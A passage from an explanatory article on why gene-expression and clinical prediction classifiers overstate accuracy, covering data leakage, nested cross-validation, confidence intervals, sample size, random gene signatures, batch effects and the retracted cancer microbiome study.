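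In nested cross-validation on the people who were not held out, a support vector machine ranked first, with an overall score of 77.6 out of 100. On the 29 held-out people it ranked sixth, with 87.0, while gradient boosting scored 93.8. The ranking evidently depends heavily on which people are in the test set. Simson and colleagues publish the results for all eight models and warn that a few changed predictions would alter the figures.

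### One patient on both sides of the split

Cross-validation software normally splits a table by row, and one patient may have several rows, for example from repeated blood samples or biopsies of several parts of a tumour. If some of a patient's samples are in the training set and others are in the test set, the classifier can score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis measured this on voice recordings, where the problem is easy to isolate. They had 195 recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom had Parkinson's disease. Using the same type of model and number of folds, they got an AUROC of 0.892 when they split by recording, but only 0.693 when they kept each person's recordings in the same fold.

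They found a more complete failure in a second dataset, with 5,875 recordings from 42 patients, where the task was to predict disease severity. Splitting by recording gave an R² of 0.105, meaning the predictions explained about a tenth of the variation in severity. Splitting by patient gave −0.037, slightly worse than predicting the average for everyone. Age had the most influence on the model. Because age differs between patients but hardly changes within one, the model had apparently learned to identify the patients.

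In the colon data, 22 patients supplied both a tumour sample and a normal one, and a random split will often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The direction of the bias is harder to guess here. This leakage could even lower the measured accuracy, because the two samples have opposite diagnoses and a nearest-neighbour rule that matched one to the other would misclassify it. Either way, the test no longer measures how well the classifier works on new patients.

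Researchers sometimes create the duplicates themselves when one class is rare, either by copying its patients' records or by using SMOTE, which generates artificial patients by blending real ones. If they do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, copies or near-copies of test patients end up in the training set. Roth found that SMOTE was no better than plain copying at preventing this problem.

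Software can also mislead people who are trying to avoid the problem. GroupKFold is a common tool for keeping each person's samples together. Datta and Miranda Soberanis shuffled the rows and reran it ten times, and it produced the same groups every time, so someone who reported ten such runs as repeats would have had only one.

### Which leaks matter most?

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare different leaks under the same conditions, by running a clean analysis and a leaky one on the same data and splits. Roth used 2,047 datasets, mostly with a few columns and many rows. For 239 of the larger ones, Roth also cut the data down to various sizes, which is helpful for judging small studies. The table gives the average increase in AUROC:

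| Leak | 50 rows | 100 rows | 200 rows | 2,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rare cases | 0.247 | 0.212 | 0.177 | 0.069 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.137 | 0.105 | 0.084 | 0.059 |
| Picking the best model on the test set | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.068 | 0.053 |
| Scaling on all data | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and changing it gives a slightly different random forest from the same patients. All the leaks except scaling are large at the sample sizes typical of gene-expression studies. Picking the best model raises the score partly because some models really are better, but Roth estimates that at about 2,000 rows or fewer, roughly 90% or more of the increase is noise.

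The results were in the same direction in Sharma's much smaller benchmark, which had eight datasets and 600 paired comparisons. Choosing variables by their relationship to the outcome before splitting the data raised the AUROC by 1.93 percentage points on average. Adding copies of a fifth of the test cases to the training set raised it by 1.52 points. Scaling and filling in missing values on the full data made no measurable difference. The largest effect, 2.42 points, came from replacing each category of a variable with its average outcome, calculated on the full data. Gene readings are not categories, but a model that also includes the hospital or the surgeon could have this problem.

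These averages would be a poor guide to the size of the leak in a genomic study. Sharma's datasets had at most 150 columns before artificial noise variables were added, and several were so easy to classify that the AUROC could not rise further. Roth found that choosing variables before splitting added only 0.001 when a dataset had fewer columns than rows. Across 49 datasets with more than one column for every ten rows, it added 0.018, and up to 0.10 where the numbers of columns and rows were about equal. In the Parkinson's blood data, which have hundreds of columns for every row, it added 0.287. Choosing genes by diagnosis before splitting is therefore the first thing to check in gene-expression studies, even though it ranks low in ordinary tabular datasets.

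### How common are these errors?

Simon wrote in 2003 that many articles in the most prominent journals made invalid claims for gene-expression classifiers because of improper cross-validation. *Critical Review of Published Microarray Studies for Cancer Outcome* (Dupuy and Simon, 2007) found that half of the papers it reviewed had at least one error serious enough to cast doubt on the conclusions, though this figure includes errors other than leakage. By 2009, Boulesteix and Strobl thought that most recent studies chose their genes inside the cross-validation folds, and they focused instead on the reporting of best results.

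Leakage still occurs in genomics and other fields. Roth cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields by mid-2024, up from 294 papers in 17 fields in 2023. The survey includes only known cases, so it doesn't show what share of all papers are affected.

A reader can often find the leak by checking the order of the steps in a paper's methods. Khan, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Improving statistical learning methods via features selection without replacement sampling*, report 96% accuracy on 130 brain samples from four types of tumour and from normal tissue. They describe first testing each probe for a statistical association with the diagnosis, which cut 54,675 probes to 20,890, and then normalising the data and running three-fold cross-validation on the 130 samples. If the steps ran in that order, the test patients' diagnoses helped to choose the probes.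 The paper also compares combinations of five classifiers and four ways of compressing the data, and highlights the best one.

The 96% may still be close to the true accuracy. If Khan and colleagues used the customary p-value cut-off of 0.05, only about 2,700 unrelated probes would have passed by chance, so most of the 20,890 probably do differ between the tissues. Keeping more than a third of the probes is also much less selective than keeping the top 50. The tissues may simply be easy to tell apart. But only a rerun with the probe selection inside the folds would show how far the 96% is from the true accuracy.

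A good check for this sort of leak is to shuffle the diagnoses and rerun the entire analysis, including gene selection. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing, and if it stays high, information is leaking. When patients have several samples with the same diagnosis, all of a patient's samples have to receive the same shuffled diagnosis. Shuffling samples individually would break the link between patient and diagnosis that the classifier uses, so the check could miss the leak.

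### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation prevents leaks from gene selection and tuning by running one cross-validation inside another. The inner one chooses the settings, and the outer one measures accuracy on patients not used to choose them. Varma and Simon found it nearly unbiased. On data with no signal, it estimated an average error of 54.2% for shrunken centroids, whose true error was 50.0%. When they made ten of the 6,000 genes differ between classes by 1 standard deviation, it estimated an error of 35.3% for the support vector machine, whose true error was 32.0%. The estimates are slightly pessimistic because each classifier trains on 39 patients instead of 40.

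The method can't make a small study precise, and it can't show how a classifier would do in another hospital. It does give an honest estimate for patients like those in the study, if researchers carry it out as follows:

1. Write a single program that performs every step that learns from the data, including filtering, scaling, gene selection, tuning and any choice between methods. Given a set of patients, it should return a finished classifier.
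2. Divide the patients into, say, five outer groups with a similar mix of diagnoses. Keep all of a patient's samples in the same group. With data from several studies, each study can form a group.
3. Set one outer group aside.
4. Divide the remaining patients into five inner groups. For each candidate setting, choose the genes and train the classifier on four of the inner groups, then count its errors on the fifth. Repeat until each inner group has been the test group once.
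5. Take the setting with the fewest errors. Choose the genes again and train a classifier with that setting on all the patients outside the outer group.
6. Apply this classifier once to the outer group and record its predictions.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for the other outer groups. Calculate the accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC from the recorded predictions, and report those figures whether or not they are the best ones seen along the way.
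8. Run the same program on all the patients to produce the classifier for future use. The figures from step 7 estimate how well classifiers built in this way perform. Testing this particular classifier requires new patients.

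## How much can a few hundred patients show when the test is clean?

A test without leakage can still give a misleading accuracy, because the test patients are a small sample of those the classifier is meant for and may by chance be easier or harder to classify than most. A gene-expression study has a few hundred patients at best, often with only a few dozen in the test set, so chance can change the measured accuracy a good deal.

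### Sampling error

Suppose a finished classifier gets 57 of 60 new patients right, an accuracy of 95%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit this result reasonably well. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) method gives an interval of 86% to 99%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 86% would have only about a 2.5% chance of getting 57 or more right, and one with a true accuracy of 99% would have only about a 2.5% chance of getting 57 or fewer right. The classifier could therefore misclassify anywhere from one patient in a hundred to one in seven. With 570 of 600 patients right, the interval would run from about 93% to 97%.

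Sensitivity and specificity are less certain than accuracy because each is calculated from only some of the patients. If 30 of the 60 patients have the disease and the classifier detects all of them, its measured sensitivity is 100%. But a classifier with a true sensitivity of 90% would also detect all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The exact interval for sensitivity runs from 88% to 100%.

By the rule of three, if a test misses none of n cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that a test misses no more than 1% of cases therefore requires about 300 cases with no misses. Golub and colleagues' classifier was correct on all 29 samples it labeled confidently, but its true accuracy on samples like those could be as low as 88%.

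### Why cross-validation looks more precise than it is

In cross-validation each patient is used for testing once, so a study of 200 patients seems to give 200 test results. Many researchers calculate a confidence interval as if those results were independent. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, tested this method on simulated studies with 90 patients and 1,000 variables, four of which predicted the outcome, where even the best possible classifier would have misclassified 20% of patients. They fitted a lasso model, ran ten-fold cross-validation and calculated 90% intervals. These intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. To reach the intended 10%, the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

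The intervals are too narrow because the folds are not independent. With ten folds, any two training sets share eight ninths of their patients. An unusual patient influences nine of the ten classifiers, so the error rates in different folds tend to rise and fall together. Patients in the same fold also get their predictions from the same classifier, so a poor classifier makes errors more likely for all of them.

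Bates and colleagues use a formula from Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) for the variance of the cross-validated error:

variance = a₁/n + a₂(n/K − 1)/n + a₃(n − n/K)/n

Here n is the number of patients, K is the number of folds, and a₁ is the variance of a single patient's error. The covariances a₂ and a₃ measure how much two patients' errors vary together, a₂ for patients in the same fold and a₃ for patients in different folds. The simple interval uses only a₁/n.

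For 90 patients and ten folds, the formula becomes (a₁ + 8a₂ + 81a₃)/90. The covariances have a combined weight of 89, so even a very weak dependence matters. If the errors for every pair of patients had a correlation of just under 0.02, the variance would be 2.65 times the simple estimate, the same ratio Bates and colleagues found in their simulation.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that a single run of cross-validation gives no unbiased estimate of this variance, so researchers can't simply estimate the missing terms from their results.

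Nadeau and Bengio had proposed a rough correction in 2003. It applies when a researcher splits the patients J times into training and test sets and averages the J results. The ordinary calculation takes the variance of those results, s², and divides it by J. The more often the researcher repeats the splitting, the smaller this becomes, although the study has no more patients than before. The correction adds a term that does not shrink:

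variance = s² × (1/J + number of test patients / number of training patients)

For one run of ten-fold cross-validation, the bracketed term is 1/10 + 1/9, or 0.21, instead of 0.10, so the interval becomes about 1.45 times as wide. For ten repeats, with 100 results, the term is 0.12 instead of 0.01, and the interval becomes about 3.5 times as wide. The correction assumes that the correlation between results depends only on the sizes of the training and test sets. Bates and colleagues object that such formulas do not account for the actual covariance, which varies with the data and the classifier.

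Their own method repeats cross-validation within many subsets of the patients to estimate how far the error estimate tends to be from the true error. They call it nested cross-validation, a name usually given to a different procedure that keeps test patients out of gene selection and tuning. In many of their examples, the resulting confidence intervals covered the true error about as often as they should.

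### Which classifier does the figure describe?

A cross-validated error could estimate either the true error of the classifier built from these particular patients or the average true error of classifiers that the same procedure would build from different samples of the same size. A hospital would want to know the first before using the classifier.

Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, cross-validation estimates the average error of rules fitted to many such datasets better than it estimates the error of the one rule a study has fitted. That rule's weights determine how well it predicts new patients, but the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the training values and the fitted ones. Once the measurements are fixed, the weights and residuals in this model are statistically independent, so a study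 that gets unusually poor weights by chance will not tend to have a higher cross-validated error. Bates and colleagues point out that cross-validating on another dataset, with the same measurements and freshly drawn outcomes, would estimate the rule's error just as well.

The proof requires more patients than variables, so it does not apply directly to gene-expression data. But statisticians have observed since at least 1995 that cross-validation estimates are only weakly related to the true error of the particular classifier being evaluated.

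Yousef (2019), in *Assessment of multiple-biomarker classifiers*, argues that the average is the more useful quantity. He writes that developers of gene-expression tests keep adding patients and retraining, so it is unreasonable to treat any such classifier as fixed. A confidence interval should then also account for random variation in which patients are used for training, which generally makes it wider than an interval for a fixed classifier. This is a good argument when researchers are judging a method, but a patient gets a result from one particular classifier.

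### How many patients does it take to build a model?

Researchers need patients to build a classifier as well as to test it. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, give a formula for the number that keeps overfitting small:

n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

- n is the number of patients needed to build the model.
- P is the number of candidate predictors, or more exactly the number of weights the researchers consider. It includes those they later drop.
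- S is the shrinkage factor. An overfitted model gives predictions that are too extreme, and S is the number by which its weights would have to be multiplied to correct this in new patients. The usual target is 0.9, a reduction of 10%.
- R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the researchers expect the model to explain. For a yes-or-no diagnosis they use the Cox–Snell version, which can't exceed 0.75 when half of the patients have the disease and has a lower maximum when the disease is rarer.
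- ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula comes from an approximation by Van Houwelingen and Le Cessie, S = 1 − P/LR. LR is the likelihood ratio statistic, which measures how much better the fitted model explains the diagnoses than a model with no predictors. If the predictors are all useless, LR is about P on average in a large sample, so S is about zero and the weights should be shrunk to zero. LR also equals −n × ln(1 − R²ₐ), where R²ₐ is the R² in the training patients, which is too high. Dividing the expected R² by S gives an estimate of R²ₐ. Substituting R²/S for R²ₐ and solving for n gives the formula.

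With S = 0.9 and R² = 0.2, (S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S) is −0.1 × −0.2513, or 0.02513. A model with 20 candidate predictors therefore needs 20/0.02513, or about 800 patients. One with 7,660 candidates, a fairly small number for a gene-expression study, needs about 305,000. The requirement stays the same if only 20 of the 7,660 genes end up in the model, because all 7,660 were candidates. With 200 patients, the formula gives a limit of about five candidate predictors.

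A stronger signal reduces the number of patients needed, but not nearly enough. With an R² of 0.5, a study needs about 250 patients for 20 candidate genes and about 94,000 for 7,660. Riley and colleagues also recommend doing three other calculations and using the largest of the four results. One calculates how many patients are needed to estimate how common the disease is. If half of the target population has it, a study needs at least 385 people to estimate that share to within five percentage points, regardless of the number of genes.

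Even these numbers may be too low for classifiers that separate patients very well. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, simulated studies with ten predictors and strengthened the signal until the AUROC reached 0.90. They looked for the smallest sample size that reliably kept the predicted risks from being too extreme. The formula's sample size was about right at moderate AUROCs but far too small at 0.90. When predictors are that strong, a small sample often comes close to perfect separation, which pushes the fitted probabilities towards 0 and 1, as Candès and Sur's analysis would suggest.

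Many studies do not meet the minimum sample size even with ordinary clinical predictors such as age and blood pressure. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (2023) checked 94 studies against the formula and found that 69 (73%) had too few patients.

### Penalised models

The formula that gives 305,000 patients for 7,660 candidate genes assumes that the program sets all P weights freely, without a penalty. S describes how much those weights would then need to shrink. The figure does not apply to a lasso classifier, whose penalty gives the weights much less freedom from the start. How much less depends on the size of the penalty, how the genes vary together and how many of them matter.

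No comparable sample-size formula for penalised models is in general use. Riley and colleagues say that sample sizes for the lasso and the elastic net need further research. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, a 2023 guide, reports that researchers hardly ever use the planning methods that exist for such data. Some of these methods rely on simulations that assume the genes vary independently, and others require data from a pilot study.

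Penalties help on average. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* (2015) tested them in simulations based on 128 patients with penile cancer, using nine predictors and very few events. All the shrinkage methods gave better calibrated risks than unpenalised fitting. But nine predictors is far fewer than the thousands in genomic datasets, and a method that works on average can still fail in a particular dataset.

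Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) show in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models* that with few patients, any estimate of the right amount of shrinkage is very uncertain. They built a model that predicted blood pressure from seven measurements in 262 people, and estimated a shrinkage factor of 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With a random 50 of those people, the estimate was 0.78 and the interval ran from 0.43 to 1.21, a range that includes both cutting the model's weights by more than half and increasing them. They conclude that penalization and shrinkage methods are least reliable when overfitting is likely to be large, which is when researchers most need them.

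The errors also tend to result in too little shrinkage. Riley and colleagues explain in their 2020 paper that a model that fits its training patients very well by luck will appear to need little shrinkage. They add that more flexible methods, such as random forests and neural networks, may need more than ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression.

### Unstable gene lists

Separate studies rarely select the same genes. If they did, the agreement would itself be evidence. For example, if two studies of 100 patients each selected the same 50 genes out of 20,000, the match would be very hard to explain by chance.

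In 2005, Michiels, Koscielny and Hill reanalysed seven studies that had used gene expression to predict cancer patients' outcomes. They drew many training sets from each study's patients and selected the genes again each time. *Clustering Gene Expression Regulators* reports that the resulting gene lists depended strongly on which patients were in the training set. It also mentions three colorectal cancer studies whose signatures had only one gene in common. In 2006, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany estimated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients before two gene lists typically shared half of their genes.

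Lists can disagree this badly even when every gene on them is truly related to the outcome. Suppose that 1,000 genes each have a true correlation of 0.3 with the outcome. In a study of 100 patients, the measured correlations will vary around 0.3 by about 0.1, so chance alone determines which 50 genes rank highest. If the errors are independent from gene to gene, a second study's top 50 will share only two or three genes with the first. The number of related genes is realistic for breast cancer. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) cites a count by Ein-Dor's group in which 1,234 of 5,852 genes were associated with outcome.

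Correlated genes can also substitute for one another in a classifier. A cell preparing to divide turns on hundreds of genes together, and any few dozen of them will show roughly how fast a tumour is growing. Two signatures with no genes in common can therefore give the same patients nearly the same scores. So an unstable gene list is weak evidence against a classifier, though it does give good reason to doubt that those particular genes drive the disease.

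Whether the prediction is stable matters more to a patient. Researchers can check this by drawing new random samples from the study's patients, rebuilding the model on each sample and comparing its predictions for the same person. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (2023) describes early work of this kind by Altman and Andersen, who found that each person's range of plausible risks was markedly wider than the original model alone had suggested.

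### Random signatures

Venet and colleagues tested whether a signature's ability to predict outcome is evidence that its genes are special. In a Dutch cohort of 295 women with breast cancer, they gave each patient a single score for each signature, based on the combination of the signature's genes that varied most between patients. They then compared survival in women with high and low scores. They first tested three signatures unrelated to cancer, from studies of laughter after a meal, mice that had lost fights, and where in the body certain skin cells come from. All three were significantly associated with survival.

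Each of 47 published breast cancer signatures was compared with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Only 18 were more strongly associated with survival than 95% of their random sets, and 11 were less strongly associated than the median random set. Larger sets did better, and more than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significantly associated with survival.

The random sets carried real information about outcome. Overfitting can't explain this, because the scores did not use the survival data. Venet and colleagues traced most of the information to cell division, which doctors have long known to be a sign of a worse prognosis. They made a proliferation index from the genes that, in normal tissue, rise and fall with PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells. In the breast tumours, 58% of the genes on the chip were correlated with this index, so a random set is very likely to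 include some of them. When they adjusted the data for the index, the published signatures lost most of their association with survival.

The usual significance test checks whether a signature predicts better than chance, and in breast cancer almost any large set of genes does. The published signatures may still be useful to doctors, and Venet and colleagues confirmed that 42 of the 47 were associated with survival. But that association is poor evidence for the biological explanations given for the signatures, or that a classifier's selected genes work better than genes picked at random. A much better test is to compare each signature with random gene sets of the same size, put through the same analysis.

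In *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* (2013), Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus replied that a random set of genes which works in one cohort will fail in others, while a signature with a real biological basis will keep working. They tested the signature from the defeated mice on patients with HER2-positive tumours, which make up about a fifth of breast cancers. In the Dutch cohort its hazard ratio had been 2.4, meaning that women in the high-risk group died at 2.4 times the rate of the others. In Liu and colleagues' three comparisons it was about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1, where 1 means no difference.

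This is a fair point about that signature, but it doesn't settle the wider question. Liu and colleagues tested only one of the three unrelated signatures, and only in a single subtype, where differences in proliferation may be less informative than in breast cancer as a whole. They were also defending a signature of their own. Venet and colleagues had repeated their comparison in a second cohort of about 400 patients. The associations were weaker there, but only about 30% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets, a smaller share than in the first cohort.

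The two groups largely agree on what makes a good test. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing a signature with 1,000 random ones of the same size and composition, and checking it in several cohorts. Their own 17-gene signature ranked between second and twelfth in such comparisons.

Saberi Ansar, Eslahchii and colleagues (2019), in *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer*, defended the published signatures by shuffling the outcomes among the patients 1,000 times. They found that 40 of 48 signatures did better with the true outcomes than with the shuffled ones. But shuffling also removes the link between proliferation and survival, so the test only confirms that the signatures have some association with outcome, which Venet and colleagues had already accepted.

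### The strength of the signal

Some diagnoses are much easier to learn from gene expression than others. As a rough example, suppose a study measures 20,000 genes unrelated to the diagnosis in 100 patients, 50 in each class. It also measures one related gene, whose average differs between the classes by half a standard deviation. The standard error of that difference is 0.2 standard deviations, so the observed difference will typically be about 2.5 standard errors. About 250 of the unrelated genes will show a larger difference by chance. If the related gene instead differs by a whole standard deviation, its observed difference will typically be about 5 standard errors, larger than for any of the unrelated genes. With the weaker gene, it would take 400 patients to get the same result.

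Hess, Wei and colleagues (2011), in *Lack of sufficiently strong informative features limits the potential of gene expression*, planted a signal of known strength in real breast cancer data, which kept the noise realistic. They took three datasets, each with 199 to 286 patients, and raised the readings of a few randomly chosen probes in a random subset of patients. They then trained classifiers to recognise the patients whose data they had altered, choosing the genes again in each training set.

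Signal strength had the greatest effect. When the readings of ten probes were doubled, 20 to 25 altered patients were enough for almost perfect classification. When the readings were raised by about 40%, the AUROC was only about 0.8 even with 100 altered patients, and the search for genes found only about four of the ten altered probes.

Hess and colleagues then looked at how strong the signals are in real clinical problems. They began with oestrogen receptor (ER) status, which divides breast cancers into two broad types with different treatments. Using 91 patients, they found large differences in many genes, with practically no risk that the top ten were false leads. They then looked for genes that predict whether chemotherapy will eliminate the cancer, again using 91 patients, all with ER-negative tumours, and estimated that about 40% of the top ten genes were false leads. They found no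 strong signature in six other problems either, including the detection of mutations in two cancer genes.

A better algorithm is unlikely to make up for a weak signal. In *Effect of training-sample size and classification difficulty on the accuracy of genomic predictors*, Popovici, Chen and colleagues compared many combinations of gene-selection methods and classifiers on three breast cancer problems of increasing difficulty. Accuracy depended mostly on the number of patients and the difficulty of the problem, and only modestly on the choice of method. For any one problem, several classifiers did equally well.

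A few hundred patients can therefore be plenty for one question and far too few for another. The easy questions are often ones doctors can already answer. Pathologists routinely determine ER status, for example, by staining a slice of the tumour. According to Hess and colleagues, many early breast cancer signatures predicted outcome largely by detecting ER status and tumour grade, which is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look. Researchers have found it hard to build classifiers that predict well within a single type of breast cancer, where doctors would most like help.

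## Why does accuracy fall in patients from another hospital or laboratory?

Cross-validation tests a classifier on patients from the same study it was trained on. Even without data leakage, the training and test patients share hospitals, laboratories, recruitment rules and a definition of disease. A classifier can come to depend on any of these, in which case its accuracy falls when that factor changes.

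The fall can be very large. Liefaard, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection*, measured RNA in blood platelets from 266 women with breast cancer and 212 women without symptoms, at six hospitals. They trained two classifiers on 71% of the women and tested them on the rest, and both had an AUROC of 0.85. They then tested both on 37 patients and 36 controls whose blood one of the six hospitals had collected later under the same protocol. The AUROCs were 0.55 and 0.54, little better than guessing. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the 95% interval for the classifier that scored 0.55 was 0.79 to 0.92 in the first test and, with 73 women, about 0.42 to 0.68 in the second.

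Differences between the hospitals and between the patient groups could have lowered accuracy. About 19% of the variance in gene expression was associated with the hospital, and the expression of genes involved in platelet activity differed between hospitals. Some hospitals processed blood within 12 hours and others within 48. In the training set, 25% of patients had stage IV cancer, compared with 5% in the later group.

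### Batch effects

A batch effect is a difference in measurements caused by when, where or how a laboratory processed the samples. Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, list the technician, the reagent lot and the time of day among the causes. They cite a survey of datasets in which 32% to 99.5% of the variables were associated with batch. Putting all samples on a common overall scale usually doesn't remove a batch effect, because the size of the effect varies from gene to gene.

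The simplest batch effect adds a constant to a gene's readings. Suppose a gene averages 8 in healthy people and 10 in patients, and the classifier's cut-off is 9. In a laboratory whose readings run 1.5 units higher, healthy people average 9.5, and the classifier labels most of them as ill. Its accuracy falls, but its AUROC does not change, because adding the same amount to everyone's reading leaves the readings in the same order. The same holds for a linear rule with thousands of genes, as long as each gene's shift is the same for everyone. Staff at the new laboratory could then correct the classifier by moving the cut-off.

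A fall in AUROC, like the one in the platelet study, therefore suggests a problem worse than a constant shift. The new samples may be noisier, the new patients may be harder to classify, or the classifier may have learned differences between batches rather than signs of the disease.

### When batches line up with diagnosis

Suppose a laboratory processes 100 samples in two batches, and most of the cancer samples happen to arrive first:

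| | Cancer | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 45 | 5 |
| Batch 2 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose also that no gene is related to the cancer, but many genes have higher readings in batch 1. A classifier uses those genes to identify the batch and labels everyone in batch 1 as having cancer. It is right for 90 of the 100 people. Cross-validation also gives about 90%, with an AUROC of 0.90, because each test fold contains the same two batches in roughly the same proportions. Nested cross-validation gives the same result, because no information about the test patients has leaked into training. At a new hospital, where all the samples belong to a third batch, the classifier gives everyone the same label and its AUROC is 0.5.

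Shuffling the diagnoses is a good check for leaks in gene selection, but it doesn't catch this problem. It breaks the link between batch and diagnosis, so accuracy falls to 50% and the analysis appears sound. Shuffling the diagnoses only within each batch is more informative because it keeps the numbers in the table the same. The classifier that relies on batch then still scores about 90%, and a classifier that has learned something about cancer should score higher than that on the true diagnoses.

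Soneson and colleagues used simulations based on real expression data to study how cross-validation performs when groups overlap with batches. They divided samples into two arbitrary groups and two batches, with four degrees of overlap between group and batch. When no gene differed between the groups, nested cross-validation estimated accuracy almost correctly only if each group was spread evenly over the batches. When some genes did differ, the estimates remained fairly reliable as long as the overlap was not too great. Complete overlap is easy to create by accident. A researcher with samples only from cancer patients may download a public dataset of healthy volunteers for comparison, and then every difference between the two laboratories looks like a difference between cancer and health.

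Datta and Miranda Soberanis looked for such a pattern in the Parkinson's blood data. The public record lists no batches, but the names of the raw files contain an enrolment code. Some codes cover both patients and controls, and others cover only one of the two:

| | Parkinson's disease | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Codes with both groups | 18 | 18 |
| Codes with one group only | 22 | 1 |

A classifier that used only each person's row would have an AUROC of about 0.75 in this dataset. The elastic net's AUROC without leakage was slightly lower, at 0.711, so that score alone is poor evidence of a signal from the disease.

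Datta and Miranda Soberanis tested whether gene expression could predict enrolment wave among the 40 patients alone. All of them have Parkinson's disease, so a classifier can't succeed by detecting it. The AUROC was 0.906, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.00. The two waves evidently differ in their expression data, though the audit can't establish whether the laboratory treated their samples differently or the study enrolled different kinds of patients. This difference also complicates biological interpretation of the Parkinson's classifier, because *KAT6A*, one of the genes it selected most consistently, was also among the best predictors of enrolment wave.

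Some of the signal remained unexplained after the audit. Among the 36 people whose codes include both patients and controls, wave can't reveal the diagnosis, because there are 18 of each. A random forest still had an AUROC of 0.838 in this subset, almost the same as its 0.844 in the full dataset. The interval runs from 0.63 to 1.00, so the signal is probably real but could be fairly weak.

### Platforms and normalisation

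Hospitals also use different instruments. Two makes of microarray use different DNA fragments to measure the same gene, and sequencing produces counts instead of brightness, so weights fitted to one kind of data can't simply be applied to another. This problem can arise even when both instruments are similarly useful for classification. The MAQC Consortium (2010), in *The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC)-II study of common practices*, reports that two types of microarray gave similar classification performance on 478 samples of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer.

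Researchers normalise data to correct for differences in scale, but many methods adjust each sample using the others processed with it. A patient's result can then depend on who else is in the batch, a problem that *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* calls test set bias.

For example, a gene might average 8 in healthy people and 10 in patients, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. The researchers subtract the average of all samples from each person's value and label anyone above zero as ill. In a study with equal groups, the overall average is 9, so patients average 1 unit above it and the classifier detects about 98% of them. At a specialist clinic where 90% of the people tested have the disease, the overall average is 9.8. Patients there average only 0.2 above it, and the classifier detects about 66% of them, even though the instrument and the gene's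 levels in each group are the same.

Normalisation can also create a signal where none exists. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, published in *Nature* in 2020 by Rob Knight's group at the University of California San Diego, reported distinctive microbial signatures for most major types of cancer. Like data on human genes, its data formed a large table of sequencing counts. Most of its classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate.

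Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reanalysed the data and found two errors. Most of the supposed microbial sequences were human, largely because the reference database contained bacterial genomes contaminated with human DNA. In bladder cancer, the original analysis reported an average of about 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, and the reanalysis found 36.

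The second error occurred when Knight's group normalised the counts to remove batch effects. None of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, contained any reads from a virus called Hepandensovirus. After normalisation, 71 of them had exactly the same value for it, 3.078874655, and only 77 of the thousands of other samples had a value that low. A classifier could therefore recognise this cancer by a virus that wasn't there. (Hepandensovirus infects shrimps.)

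Gihawi and colleagues then selected 66 microbes and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero, so the raw table contained no information. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values and ran the original classification code. Across 32 cancer types, the median sensitivity was 94% and the median specificity 90%, and 14 of the 32 classifiers did at least as well as the published ones. Everything these classifiers learned must have come from the normalisation.

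Gihawi and colleagues say they don't know exactly where the normalisation went wrong. Knight's group gave the program the type of sample, such as tumour or blood, rather than the type of cancer as once suspected, according to a correction in *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses*, a 2023 blog post. Cancer type could still have affected the normalisation indirectly. If a sequencing centre handled mostly one cancer, an adjustment specific to that centre would turn the zeros in its data into a value that other cancers rarely have.

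In a February 2024 paper, Knight's group defended its conclusions, arguing that the signatures held up under other methods. *Nature* retracted the original paper that June. According to the retraction notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), expert reviewers had confirmed that some findings were affected and the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. By then more than a dozen other studies had used the same data. The dataset was not small, with over 17,000 samples, and a held-out test could not have exposed the error because the normalisation had already altered the test samples too.

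### Clear-cut cases and healthy volunteers

Accuracy can also fall even when the laboratory work is identical, if the new patients are harder to classify. Many studies compare people who definitely have a disease with people who feel well. But doctors order tests for people in between, who have early disease or symptoms with another cause.

Suppose a blood test detects 95% of advanced cancers and 50% of early ones. In a study where 80% of the cancers are advanced, its sensitivity is 86%. In a screening programme where 20% are advanced, its sensitivity is 59%. The drop comes entirely from the different mix of patients, because the test detects each stage at the same rate in both places.

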